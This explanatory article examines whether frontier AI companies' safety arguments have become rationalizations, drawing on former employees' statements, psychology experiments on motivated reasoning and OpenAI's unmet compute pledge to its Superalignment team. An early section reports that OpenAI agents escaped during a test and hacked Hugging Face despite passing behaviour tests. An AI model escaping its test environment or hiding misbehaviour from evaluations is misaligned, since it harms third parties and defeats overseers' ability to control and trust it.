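# What former AI company employees say about safety arguments turning into rationalization

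## The companies, their safety rationale and the people who left

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, companies that train some of the most capable general-purpose AI models in the world. All three have employed researchers to study how future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each given safety as a reason for building those systems. Since 2024, people who left the three companies have said publicly that safety no longer guides what their former employers do. Their accounts can be read as saying that the safety reasons have become rationalizations, meaning that people still use them, often sincerely, to defend decisions the reasons no longer drive. Few of the former employees use that word, and judging whether it fits requires some knowledge of the companies' original reasons.

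### What the companies do

DeepMind is the oldest of the three. Demis Hassabis and others founded it in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Its current models are called Gemini. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started as a non-profit in 2015. According to OpenAI (2023), the non-profit's board stayed in charge when the company restructured in 2019 to raise capital. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dates from 2021. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, put OpenAI's value at $852 billion and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

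OpenAI's stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of intellectual work. From its founding, the company also employed many researchers on "AGI safety". *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) describes their work as finding techniques to keep a future AGI from posing a catastrophic danger.

The usual defence of paying people to study machines that nobody has built yet is that the work should be done early. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) illustrates this with chess. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. Engineers who build a system more capable than themselves would be in the novice's position, unable to tell whether it was pursuing the goals they meant to give it, so they would want to have worked out how to check it before they built it.

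The work is also useful sooner than that. Goldman says AGI safety researchers came up with some of the most effective ways to stop today's models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons. A company therefore has both commercial and safety reasons to keep these researchers, so the existence of a safety team is weak evidence of what drives its decisions.

Many AI researchers thought the concern was exaggerated. Goldman's 2024 article names Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who believed AGI was decades away. The concern has since become less hypothetical. OpenAI disclosed that in 2026 some of its own agents got out onto the internet during a company test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo testified to New York's City Council that those agents had "reasonable-looking scores" on tests of whether they behaved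 as intended (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*).

### "Better us than them"

The argument for building a technology one considers dangerous predates OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, later the company's chief executive, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If so, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, while the staff would earn startup-like pay if it worked. The project would comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it, he wrote. Musk replied the same evening that this was probably worth a conversation. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints the exchange, which came out in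 Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

The fear of Google was largely a fear of DeepMind. In a 2016 email, Musk called a potential DeepMind victory "really bad news" and worried that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. Ten years later, he told a jury that OpenAI exists because Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life (Fortune, 2026). Musk was suing Altman at the time, so he had a stake in how the jury saw OpenAI's origins. The emails are better evidence because the founders wrote them before the lawsuit.

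At its strongest, the argument that grew out of this runs as follows.

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it.
2. How well it goes depends partly on who leads, so a careful developer at the front is better than a careless one.
3. Useful safety research needs the most capable models, which means that careful people cannot do it from far behind.
4. A company at the front learns things that governments need to know, and can help them write rules.

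Anthropic has given the clearest short version of the first two steps. *Claude's Constitution*, the January 2026 document setting out the character the company wants its models to have, admits that it looks peculiar to build something one considers potentially among the most dangerous technologies in history. The company calls its position "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to cede it to others. The argument depends on that condition, so someone who thinks governments could stop or greatly slow the technology has no reason to take the bet.

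In 2023 Anthropic gave four reasons for the third step. The worst problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Researchers need to see how a method's behaviour changes as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* similarly claims that the company's best safety work came from its most capable models. Anthropic conceded that small models could conceivably be enough for such research, but did not believe they were. This is an empirical judgement on which informed people can differ without deceiving themselves.

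OpenAI began early on the fourth step. Clark (2018) testified for the company before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives about ethics, jobs and the need to measure and forecast AI progress. Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022, told Goldman that, as he understood the plan that year, companies would test their models for long-term risks and promise in advance what they would do if a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Lawmakers could then use those promises as a template.

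Staying at the frontier is expensive, so the argument also justifies making money. Anthropic calls commercial success "central to our mission", because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. The rationale is hard to check from outside, because a company that sincerely followed it and one that cared only about profit would both raise billions, ship products and try to stay ahead.

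Years before any of the public resignations, two of OpenAI's founders admitted that money had influenced their own judgement. In September 2017, during negotiations over the organisation's future structure, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they feared the proposed structure could leave Musk with absolute control over AGI. They said they had not pressed this concern because they had let the prospect of a financial return two or three years away drive their decisions. They also told Altman that they could not see why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons had changed.

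### The Charter

If ordinary business decisions fit both the safety rationale and the profit motive, the revealing cases are those in which the rationale would require a company to give something up. OpenAI wrote one such case into its Charter, a statement of principles covered by TNW (2018). OpenAI said its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among staff and stakeholders. It worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions, so it committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

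The clause follows from OpenAI's argument that it should lead because a careful company should, since that reason no longer holds if a careful rival is ahead. But OpenAI decides which rivals count as safety-conscious, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. In the same document, OpenAI also commits to being on the "cutting edge of AI capabilities", arguing that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. That commitment always applies, while the clause takes effect only when OpenAI recognises that its conditions have been met.

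The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. By then OpenAI had also published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which doesn't include the Charter's promise to stop and assist. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This is a looser commitment, because no specific event triggers it and OpenAI need not yield to anyone. He also promised that OpenAI would be open about when and why its principles change.

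Anthropic had its own version of a stopping condition. In 2023 it said that AI safety might prove unsolvable, and that its job would then be to gather the evidence, warn the world and help direct global efforts towards preventing dangerous AI. It also planned to commit publicly to building models beyond a certain capability only if safety standards could be met.

### How Anthropic left OpenAI

Seven senior OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei, left in 2020 and 2021 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Whatever their disagreements with OpenAI, they kept the idea that careful people should build powerful AI and applied it to their own company. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* describes their thesis as starting from the familiar premise that powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded companies reach the frontier.

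The argument had now been used twice, first against Google and then, in effect, against OpenAI. Anyone who trusts themselves more than the current leader can use it, and each new company that does so adds a competitor to the race that OpenAI's Charter warned about. The argument may still hold, because one more careful company may be worth some extra speed if the technology is coming anyway. The disagreement is then about how much each new company speeds up the race. The founders' own record is awkward here, because several of them worked out the "scaling laws" in 2019, which showed that AI improves predictably with more computing power and data, and the same team led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model. They could answer that others would soon have done the same.

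Anthropic acknowledged the tension in 2023. It wrote that it had to avoid letting research done for safety's sake speed up the release of dangerous technology, and it allowed that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development" in expecting rapid progress. As an example of restraint, it said it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 but chose to use it for safety research first, releasing it to the public only after other companies' public models had narrowed the gap. The example comes from the company itself, but it still counts as evidence because a company gives something up when it holds back a product.

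### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later OpenAI decided to rehire him, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The law firm WilmerHale then investigated for the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the cause was a loss of trust between Altman and the directors, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. The summary is OpenAI's own, but former director Helen Toner gave a compatible account in court in 2026, describing a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Kokotajlo still saw the outcome as a turning point for safety, because he thought the directors who left were the ones who focused on it.

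### Public accounts, 2024 to autumn 2026

Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, and more departures followed in May. Most of the people in the table spoke for themselves, on social media, to reporters or under oath. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) was a joint statement whose signatories included current staff. SB 1047, the subject of one letter, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The table is a selection, so the gap between August 2024 and May 2026 does not mean former employees were silent.

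| Date | Who | Former employer | Form of statement | Main charge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI | Resignation statement on X | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Goldman |
| 4 June 2024 | Seven named and six anonymous signatories | Mostly OpenAI; also Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Open letter | Companies have financial incentives to avoid oversight, and confidentiality agreements keep staff quiet | Hilton and colleagues |
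| August 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders | OpenAI | Letter on SB 1047 | OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith" | Goldman |
| 26 August 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Interview with *Fortune* | OpenAI was marginalising people who focus on AGI safety, and nearly half had left | Goldman |
| 11 May 2026 | Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI | Court testimony | Confirmed his 2023 memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" | Ortutay and O'Brien |
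| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, earlier OpenAI | Public resignation | AI companies were "gambling" with human lives | Gioino |
| 5 October 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, earlier OpenAI | Voluntary testimony, New York City Council | AI writes most of the companies' code and people no longer check it carefully | Gioino |
| 5 October 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Testimony under subpoena, same hearing | The industry may wrongly believe that it has solved its safety problems | Gioino |
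| 5 October 2026 | Alex Turner | Google DeepMind | Testimony under subpoena, same hearing | Google signed a Pentagon deal before its executives had finished evaluating his proposed limits | Gioino |

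## How to tell rationalization from bad faith and honest disagreement

Former employees have made different kinds of charges. Kokotajlo and Saunders accused OpenAI of dishonesty when they wrote that its complaints about SB 1047 did not seem to be in good faith. Leike's complaint that safety had lost out to products could be true even if everyone at OpenAI meant what they said. Neither is quite a charge of rationalization, which is harder to prove because the person doing it may be sincere.

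### One sentence, five states of mind

Suppose an AI company could release its strongest model in March, but its safety team wants to wait until September. A rival plans to release a similar model in June. An executive chooses March and tells the staff, "We must lead in order to be safe." This is a short form of the "better us than them" argument, and at least five states of mind could lead her to make it.

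She and the safety team may have an honest strategic disagreement, one that comes from different evidence, forecasts or values rather than self-interest. She thinks the rival is careless and that the industry will copy the testing standards of whoever arrives first, while the safety team thinks the rival is no worse than they are. Each side could explain to the other how it reached its view.

Or she may have reached the same view by motivated reasoning, which means favouring evidence for the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Her shares will be worth more after a March release. She reads two reports on the rival, finds three faults in the reassuring one and none in the alarming one, and sincerely concludes that the rival is dangerous.

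Her sentence is a rationalization if it defends the decision but wasn't the reason for it. Suppose the board settled on March after seeing how little cash was left. The executive has to explain the date to the staff, and she gives the explanation the company has always given. She may well believe it as she says it.

Someone argues in bad faith when they give reasons they know are untrue or not their own. In the bad-faith version, she thinks leading does nothing for safety and has told her husband so, but she still gives safety as her reason at work because her best researchers would resign if she said what she thinks.

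The company's priorities may also have changed. Five years ago the executive would have waited until September. She now cares more about the diseases the model could help cure, and would say so if anyone asked. The old sentence is still in her speeches because nobody has rewritten them. People can change their priorities openly or deceive themselves about the change, so this explanation sometimes overlaps with the others.

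The staff hear the same sentence and see the same release date in every version. The versions differ in what the executive would do if circumstances were different, for example if the rival cancelled its model.

| State of mind | Does she believe the sentence? | Would she wait until September if the rival cancelled? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest strategic disagreement | Yes | Yes |
| Motivated reasoning | Yes | Probably, once she could no longer explain the news away |
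| Rationalization | Often | No, she would find another reason for March |
| Bad faith | No | No, though she would need a new story for the staff |
| Changed priorities | Partly | Only if her other goals allowed it |

People often build rationalizations from beliefs they reached through motivated reasoning, but the two differ in whether evidence can change the decision. Colleagues with good enough evidence can argue an executive out of a decision based on a biased belief. Refuting a rationalization does not change the decision, because the decision was not based on it.

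These distinctions are harder to apply to companies, because only people have states of mind. One director may vote for March out of concern about the rival and another for the money. If a company promotes people who already believe what suits it, its spokespeople can be entirely sincere without anyone having deceived themselves.

### How people come to believe what suits them

Psychologists have a good deal of evidence that people can sincerely believe what suits them. Kunda (1990) reviewed this evidence in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* and proposed a mechanism. She distinguished an accuracy goal, wanting the right answer whatever it is, from a directional goal, wanting a particular answer.

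In Kunda's account, people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion only if they succeed. The bias enters while they search their memories. They recall facts and rules that support the conclusion and combine them into new beliefs, without noticing that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase borrowed from earlier researchers.

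Some of the evidence comes from memory experiments in which researchers led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. People in the introversion group recalled more times they had been introverted, and recalled them faster. But extraverts who had just heard the case for introversion still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than introverts rated themselves.

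Motives can also affect which rules of inference people apply. In a well-known puzzle, a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green, and people estimate the probability that it was. They typically ignore how common green cars are. People asked to answer as the green car company's lawyer did take this into account, and gave much lower estimates if green cars were rare. Kunda conceded that the "lawyers" might have thought harder, since the experiment did not test whether they would also have considered how common green cars are when doing so hurt their client.

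An experiment on caffeine more closely resembles an AI company assessing a safety report. Kunda and a colleague gave people a detailed description of a study. In one version caffeine sped up a serious disease, and in the other it slowed the disease down. Heavy caffeine users were less persuaded by the first version, and light users were less persuaded by the second. The people with something to lose listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated them as less sound. They could still tell the stronger parts of the study from the weaker ones, so they were biased even though they had read it carefully.

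Kunda suggests that the wish may only determine which question a person asks. People tend to test an idea by looking for examples that fit it, even when they don't care about the answer. Researchers found that people asked whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted behaviour than people asked whether they were introverted. An executive who asks herself whether leading makes the world safer will think of ways it does. If she asked whether waiting would make it safer, she might think of quite different things.

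Being clever or conscientious may not do much to prevent rationalization. Kunda suspected that wanting to be accurate could sometimes make the bias worse, because someone who thinks harder can build a better case for what they already want to believe. Nobody had seriously tested this idea when Kunda wrote.

### Experiments that give people a side

Studies that compare heavy and light coffee drinkers are weakened by the possibility that the two groups held different beliefs to begin with. Economists and legal scholars avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to sides. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues did this with a lawsuit over a road accident in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes their procedure.

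1. Two people received the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Each knew that the other had identical material.
2. Each wrote down what a neutral party would consider a fair settlement, and guessed what a judge who had read the same pages had awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a bonus.
3. They had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Every five minutes without agreement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, and every $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar.
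4. If they failed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

The only thing the researchers varied was when people learned which side they were on. Some knew from the start whether they were the motorcyclist or the driver. Others found out after reading the case and writing down their estimates, just before negotiating.

Knowing one's side while reading made a large difference. In a table of earlier experiments, *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) reports that the gap between the two sides' predictions of the award was about $25,500 wider among pairs who knew their roles before reading. These people read the same pages as everyone else and could earn money by guessing correctly, so it is hard to attribute the gap to different information or posturing. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concluded that the bias comes from selective evaluation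 of information and causes negotiations to fail. The size of the effect is less certain, because when Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, their effects were on average about half as large.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same lawsuit to test a remedy on 49 pairs of business students, whose results counted towards their course grades. All the students knew their roles from the start, but those in 23 of the pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Only one of those 23 pairs (4%) failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was under $5,000 for the pairs who had made the lists and almost $22,000 for the rest. The sample is small, but the predictions and the settlement rates both suggest that listing weaknesses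 helped.

In earlier work, the researchers had only warned negotiators about the bias, which changed neither the bias nor the rate of settlement. The negotiators expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

A company executive argues on behalf of an organisation, so is more like a lawyer than a party to a lawsuit. Stark and Milyavsky, who ran a similar exercise with 468 law students, report that earlier studies had found self-serving judgements of fairness among lawyers and law students who represent someone else. Real negotiations are harder to interpret. Babcock and Loewenstein also studied pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where one issue was which other districts each side considered comparable. Autor lists "strategic statements" among the limitations of this work. A union that compares its members with teachers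 in richer districts may believe the comparison is fair, or may just be bargaining. Anyone judging an AI company by its public statements has the same difficulty.

Schwardmann and colleagues looked for the bias among people who argue well and often. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, where organisers randomly assign speakers to argue for or against a motion and give them 15 minutes to prepare. Before learning the motion, both sides held the same beliefs on average. After preparing, but before any speeches, each side was more inclined to believe facts that helped its case, with a gap of 7.2 percentage points between the sides. Each side was also more confident that teams arguing its position would win the same debate in other rooms, where the debaters' own skill made no difference. That gap was 5.9 points. At that stage, the assigned side had no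 clear effect on how debaters divided money between charities related to the motion.

An hour of debate didn't close these gaps, though the debaters learned more of the other side's arguments. The researchers also raised the prize for accurate answers from €5 to €50 and found no clear difference. The gap in factual beliefs was less than half as large among the more experienced debaters, but they were just as overconfident about their side's chances.

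These effects are modest, about a fifth of the average in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed, and nobody became a convert. An AI executive makes the same case for years, with much more at stake than a competitive debater has. That could make the effect larger, but none of these experiments tested comparable conditions.

The debaters shifted partly because they had collected more arguments for their own side and did not fully correct for that imbalance. This can happen to someone who has no wish for the conclusion to be true. A policy team that spends its days writing the case for staying at the frontier might come to overrate that case simply because it knows it so well.

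Imperfect Cognitions' *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers on the effect of money. People took an intellectual test and then bet on how well they had done. Those who knew they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well were more confident in their performance, even though the bets rewarded accuracy.

But people do not always come to believe what someone pays them to say. In a 1959 experiment, the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a boring task and then tell someone else that it was enjoyable. According to Schwardmann and colleagues' table, people paid $1 to say this later rated the task 1.8 points higher than a comparison group did, on a scale from −5 to 5, while those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie,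 so the people who got it had no need to believe the lie and were in something like bad faith, while those who got $1 had rationalized.

Kunda reports that later researchers narrowed the conditions for this effect to cases where people feel they have freely chosen to do something with foreseeable bad consequences, which threatens their view of themselves as decent and intelligent. Someone who worries about AI risk and builds AI for a living might well be in that position, and if so, her self-image could matter more than her salary. These experiments cannot show how much AI companies' incentives affect what their staff believe.

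### When the same evidence looks different

People with different prior beliefs can read the same evidence differently without being motivated to do so. This old objection to research on motivated reasoning applies outside the laboratory, where nobody assigns people to sides at random. Kunda says that critics in the 1970s made it the most damaging argument against the field. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand renewed it for research on politics in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, arguing that the standard study designs often undermine conclusions about cause. Researchers call this an identification problem because more than one cause fits the data, so they cannot identify which was responsible.

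In a 1979 experiment that Kunda discusses, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Each group was more critical of the methods of the study that contradicted its view. Some of this apparent bias follows from ordinary probability.

Suppose Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that having a careful company at the frontier makes a catastrophe less likely, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. Neither works for an AI company or owns shares in one. Then a new study concludes that the claim is false. Before reading the conclusion, both gave the study a 50% chance of being sound. For simplicity, assume that a sound study always gets the right answer and a flawed one is right half the time.

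For Ana, the study could have come out negative in two ways. It may be sound and the claim false, with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, or it may be flawed and negative by luck, with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. By Bayes' rule, her probability that the study is sound is now 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.25), or 29%. Ben uses 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 instead of 0.10 and gets 62%. The claim can still be true only if the study is flawed, so Ana's probability for the claim is 0.25 × 0.8 ÷ 0.35, or 57%, and Ben's is 0.25 × 0.2 ÷ 0.65, or 8%.

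| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the claim is true, before the study | 80% | 20% |
| Probability that the claim is true, after the study | 57% | 8% |
| Probability that the study is sound, before its conclusion | 50% | 50% |
| Probability that the study is sound, after its conclusion | 29% | 62% |

Ana now thinks the study is probably flawed, and Ben thinks it is probably sound. Both followed the rules of probability and neither had anything to gain, but someone who heard only their opinions might suspect either of them of bias.

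Suppose an executive starts with the same beliefs as Ana but ends at 75% instead of 57%. A motive might explain the 18-point difference. But to know that the executive should have ended at 57%, an outsider would need to know how confident she was beforehand and how much she trusted studies of this kind, and she is unlikely to have written either down. Even a correct update would not rule out bias, since she could have reached her original 80% through motivated reasoning years earlier.

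Kunda tried to answer the objection by finding people who shared the prior beliefs but not the stake. She had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who were heavy caffeine users were less convinced than women who were light users. Heavy and light users did not differ in this way among men, who had presumably heard the same things about caffeine. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the danger as serious.

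She also argued that motivated reasoning is the simpler explanation, because a single motivational process can account for many findings that would otherwise each require a special assumption about people's prior beliefs. This is a good reason to think that motivated reasoning is real and common, but it is weak evidence that a particular executive is doing it, since that executive may just have unusual prior beliefs. People who already found the safety case for building AI convincing were also more likely to join an AI company.

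### Five indicators

Outsiders cannot rerun these experiments on the leaders of AI companies, but they can look for patterns in what those leaders have said and done that resemble the experimental results. Five patterns are useful indicators, though none rules out every innocent explanation.

1. The reasons change while the conclusion stays the same. An executive says that her company must lead because its rival is careless. The rival improves, and she now says that the company must lead because safety research needs the largest models. If she had really relied on the rival's carelessness, she should at least have become less sure of her conclusion. Sutskever and Brockman were using this indicator in 2017 when they told Altman that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. Honest disagreement remains possible, because a conclusion can have several good reasons behind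 it and people tend to mention whichever is topical. So does bad faith, since a liar will also choose reasons to suit the audience.

2. The standard of proof depends on which answer pays. A company might demand strong evidence of danger before it delays a product, but accept weak evidence of safety before it launches one. This resembles the caffeine experiment, in which people found more fault with a study that threatened them. Different prior beliefs can produce the same pattern, as they did with Ana and Ben. It may also be reasonable to set different standards when mistakes have different costs. An executive who thinks that any delay would hand the lead to a reckless rival has an honest reason to want strong evidence before she delays. One way to check is to ask how the company would have treated the same evidence if it had come out the other way. Researchers who put a question like this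 to people in a later version of the capital punishment experiment found that it removed the bias, whereas telling people to be objective had not. Sometimes the company's history provides an answer, for instance if it praised a test when its models passed and dismissed the same test when they failed.

3. Private and public statements differ. This is mainly evidence of bad faith, and it counts somewhat against rationalization, because an executive who has persuaded herself will tend to write the same thing in a private email that she says on stage. Consistency between the two makes lying less likely. It does nothing to separate honest belief from motivated reasoning or sincere rationalization. Altman's 2015 email to Musk gave much the same reason for starting an AI project that OpenAI later gave in public, although he was trying to win Musk over, so even this was not a purely private thought.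 Where private and public statements conflict, the speaker may have changed her mind in between, or may have been trying out a doubt that she later rejected. In a large company the two statements may also come from people who simply disagree.

4. The company's stated conditions for changing course are met, and nothing changes. This is the most informative of the five for a charge of rationalization, because the company set the standard before it had to pay for meeting it. The negotiators who wrote down their estimates before learning their side were in a similar position, and their estimates were less biased. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI is a condition of this kind. If such a condition were clearly met and the company carried on with the same justification, it would be hard to maintain that the justification was driving its decisions. Its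 priorities might have changed, however, or it might have learned something that showed the condition to be a bad one. Honest revision is more plausible if the company announced the change and gave its reasons before the condition became expensive. Vague conditions make for weak evidence, since people can honestly disagree about whether events have met them.

5. People without the stake judge differently. At two of the debating competitions, the adjudicators answered the same factual questions as the debaters. On average their beliefs fell between those of the two sides, and they were slightly more likely to win the prize for accuracy. The nearest equivalents for an AI company are independent researchers and people who have left. If most of them reject an argument that most of the staff accept, self-interest is one explanation. Another is that the staff have seen evidence that outsiders have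 not, and another is that the company hired people who already agreed with it. Truly neutral judges are also scarcer here than at a debating competition. Academics may compete with the companies for researchers and attention, and former employees can have grievances, reputations or shares that affect their own judgement.

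## Charges that OpenAI gave up its safety commitments

On 17 May 2024, Jan Leike explained on X why he had resigned from OpenAI, where he led research on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He wrote that he had been disagreeing with the company's leaders about its "core priorities for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point", and that over the past years safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He ended by telling the colleagues he was leaving that he believed they could change the culture and was counting on them. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported the posts the same day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

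He would hardly have made that appeal if he thought they were only pretending to care.

Outsiders can, in principle, measure computing power more easily than safety culture. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (computing power). Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made a public promise about the team's compute.

### The 20% pledge

OpenAI made the promise when it launched the Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people within four years. Developers train current models partly by having people judge their answers, which won't work once the judges are in the position of the chess novice. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, check it thoroughly, and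 then run it on a very large scale. One check was to deliberately train some models to have the wrong aims and see whether the team's methods caught them.

A plan like this needs a lot of chips, so OpenAI promised to use "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" on the problem. Leike said at the time that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

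Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it got a far smaller share of the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned this team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that its more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of compute. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

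Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, made a similar claim under his own name that September. He told a US Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed" (*Written Testimony*, Saunders, 2024). A 2026 *New Yorker* article, cited by Tech Brew, put the team's share of computing power at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

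Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what it had promised. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, and gave three possible readings. Suppose the chips that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The readings would then give budgets like these:

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
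| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| A little at first, most of it in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

The team lasted about ten months, all in Year 1. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team 2 units, refused every request for more, and still been on schedule when it closed the team. That reading has some basis, because the plan was to build an automated researcher first and only then run it at scale. But the team would have had to last until Year 4 to benefit.

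The *New Yorker*'s figure is also hard to interpret because the pledge was for a fixed quantity of compute, which becomes a smaller share of the total as a company buys more chips. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, a fixed allocation that was 5% of the total in Year 1 would be about 0.6% in Year 4. A share of 1–2% could therefore mean a large shortfall or none, depending on the date and the total used to calculate it. Kahn's sources provide stronger evidence because they compared the team's allocation with what OpenAI had secured in July 2023.

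OpenAI said in 2024 that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not one team, and that it was still keeping it. Parts of the 2023 announcement support that broader reading. Leike and Sutskever called their team the company's "chief basic research bet" on the problem and expected many other teams to contribute. However, they opened the announcement by saying that OpenAI was starting a new team and dedicating the compute "to this effort", which most readers would take to mean the team. They also described the team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on making products like ChatGPT safe. So OpenAI could fairly count another team's compute towards the 20% if it was spent on controlling superintelligent systems, but not if it was spent on stopping ChatGPT from insulting people.

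### Why the team might have gone short

If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI put other things ahead of the pledge when it allocated chips. Either its priorities had changed or the pledge was never as high a priority as the announcement suggested. Either could have happened without self-deception, and OpenAI's leaders may have had respectable reasons.

OpenAI may have had too few chips to meet every request, since large numbers of people were using ChatGPT and the company was training new models. But the pledge was for compute that OpenAI had already secured, so a shortage of new chips did not stop the company from keeping its word. The shortage only meant that keeping the pledge would leave less compute for ChatGPT and new models.

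OpenAI may also have thought that safety researchers would do more good elsewhere in the company. After Sutskever and Leike left, it told the roughly 25 remaining members of their team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* describes OpenAI as folding them into its wider research arm instead of keeping them "cloistered", but adds that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough weight. Researchers who sit next to the people building the models might well have more influence on them. Kokotajlo, by then a public critic of the company, told Goldman that some of the team had moved to places where they could work on similar projects. This is a reasonable defence of the reorganisation, but it can't explain why OpenAI refused the team's requests for chips months earlier.

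Another possibility is that OpenAI's leaders had changed their minds about which research was useful. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike on X, thanking him and describing an approach that, in Kahn's reading, put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about controlling far more powerful ones. Someone could honestly hold this view, since methods for controlling systems that nobody has built may turn out to be useless. Leike and Sutskever had themselves expected their research priorities to "evolve substantially".

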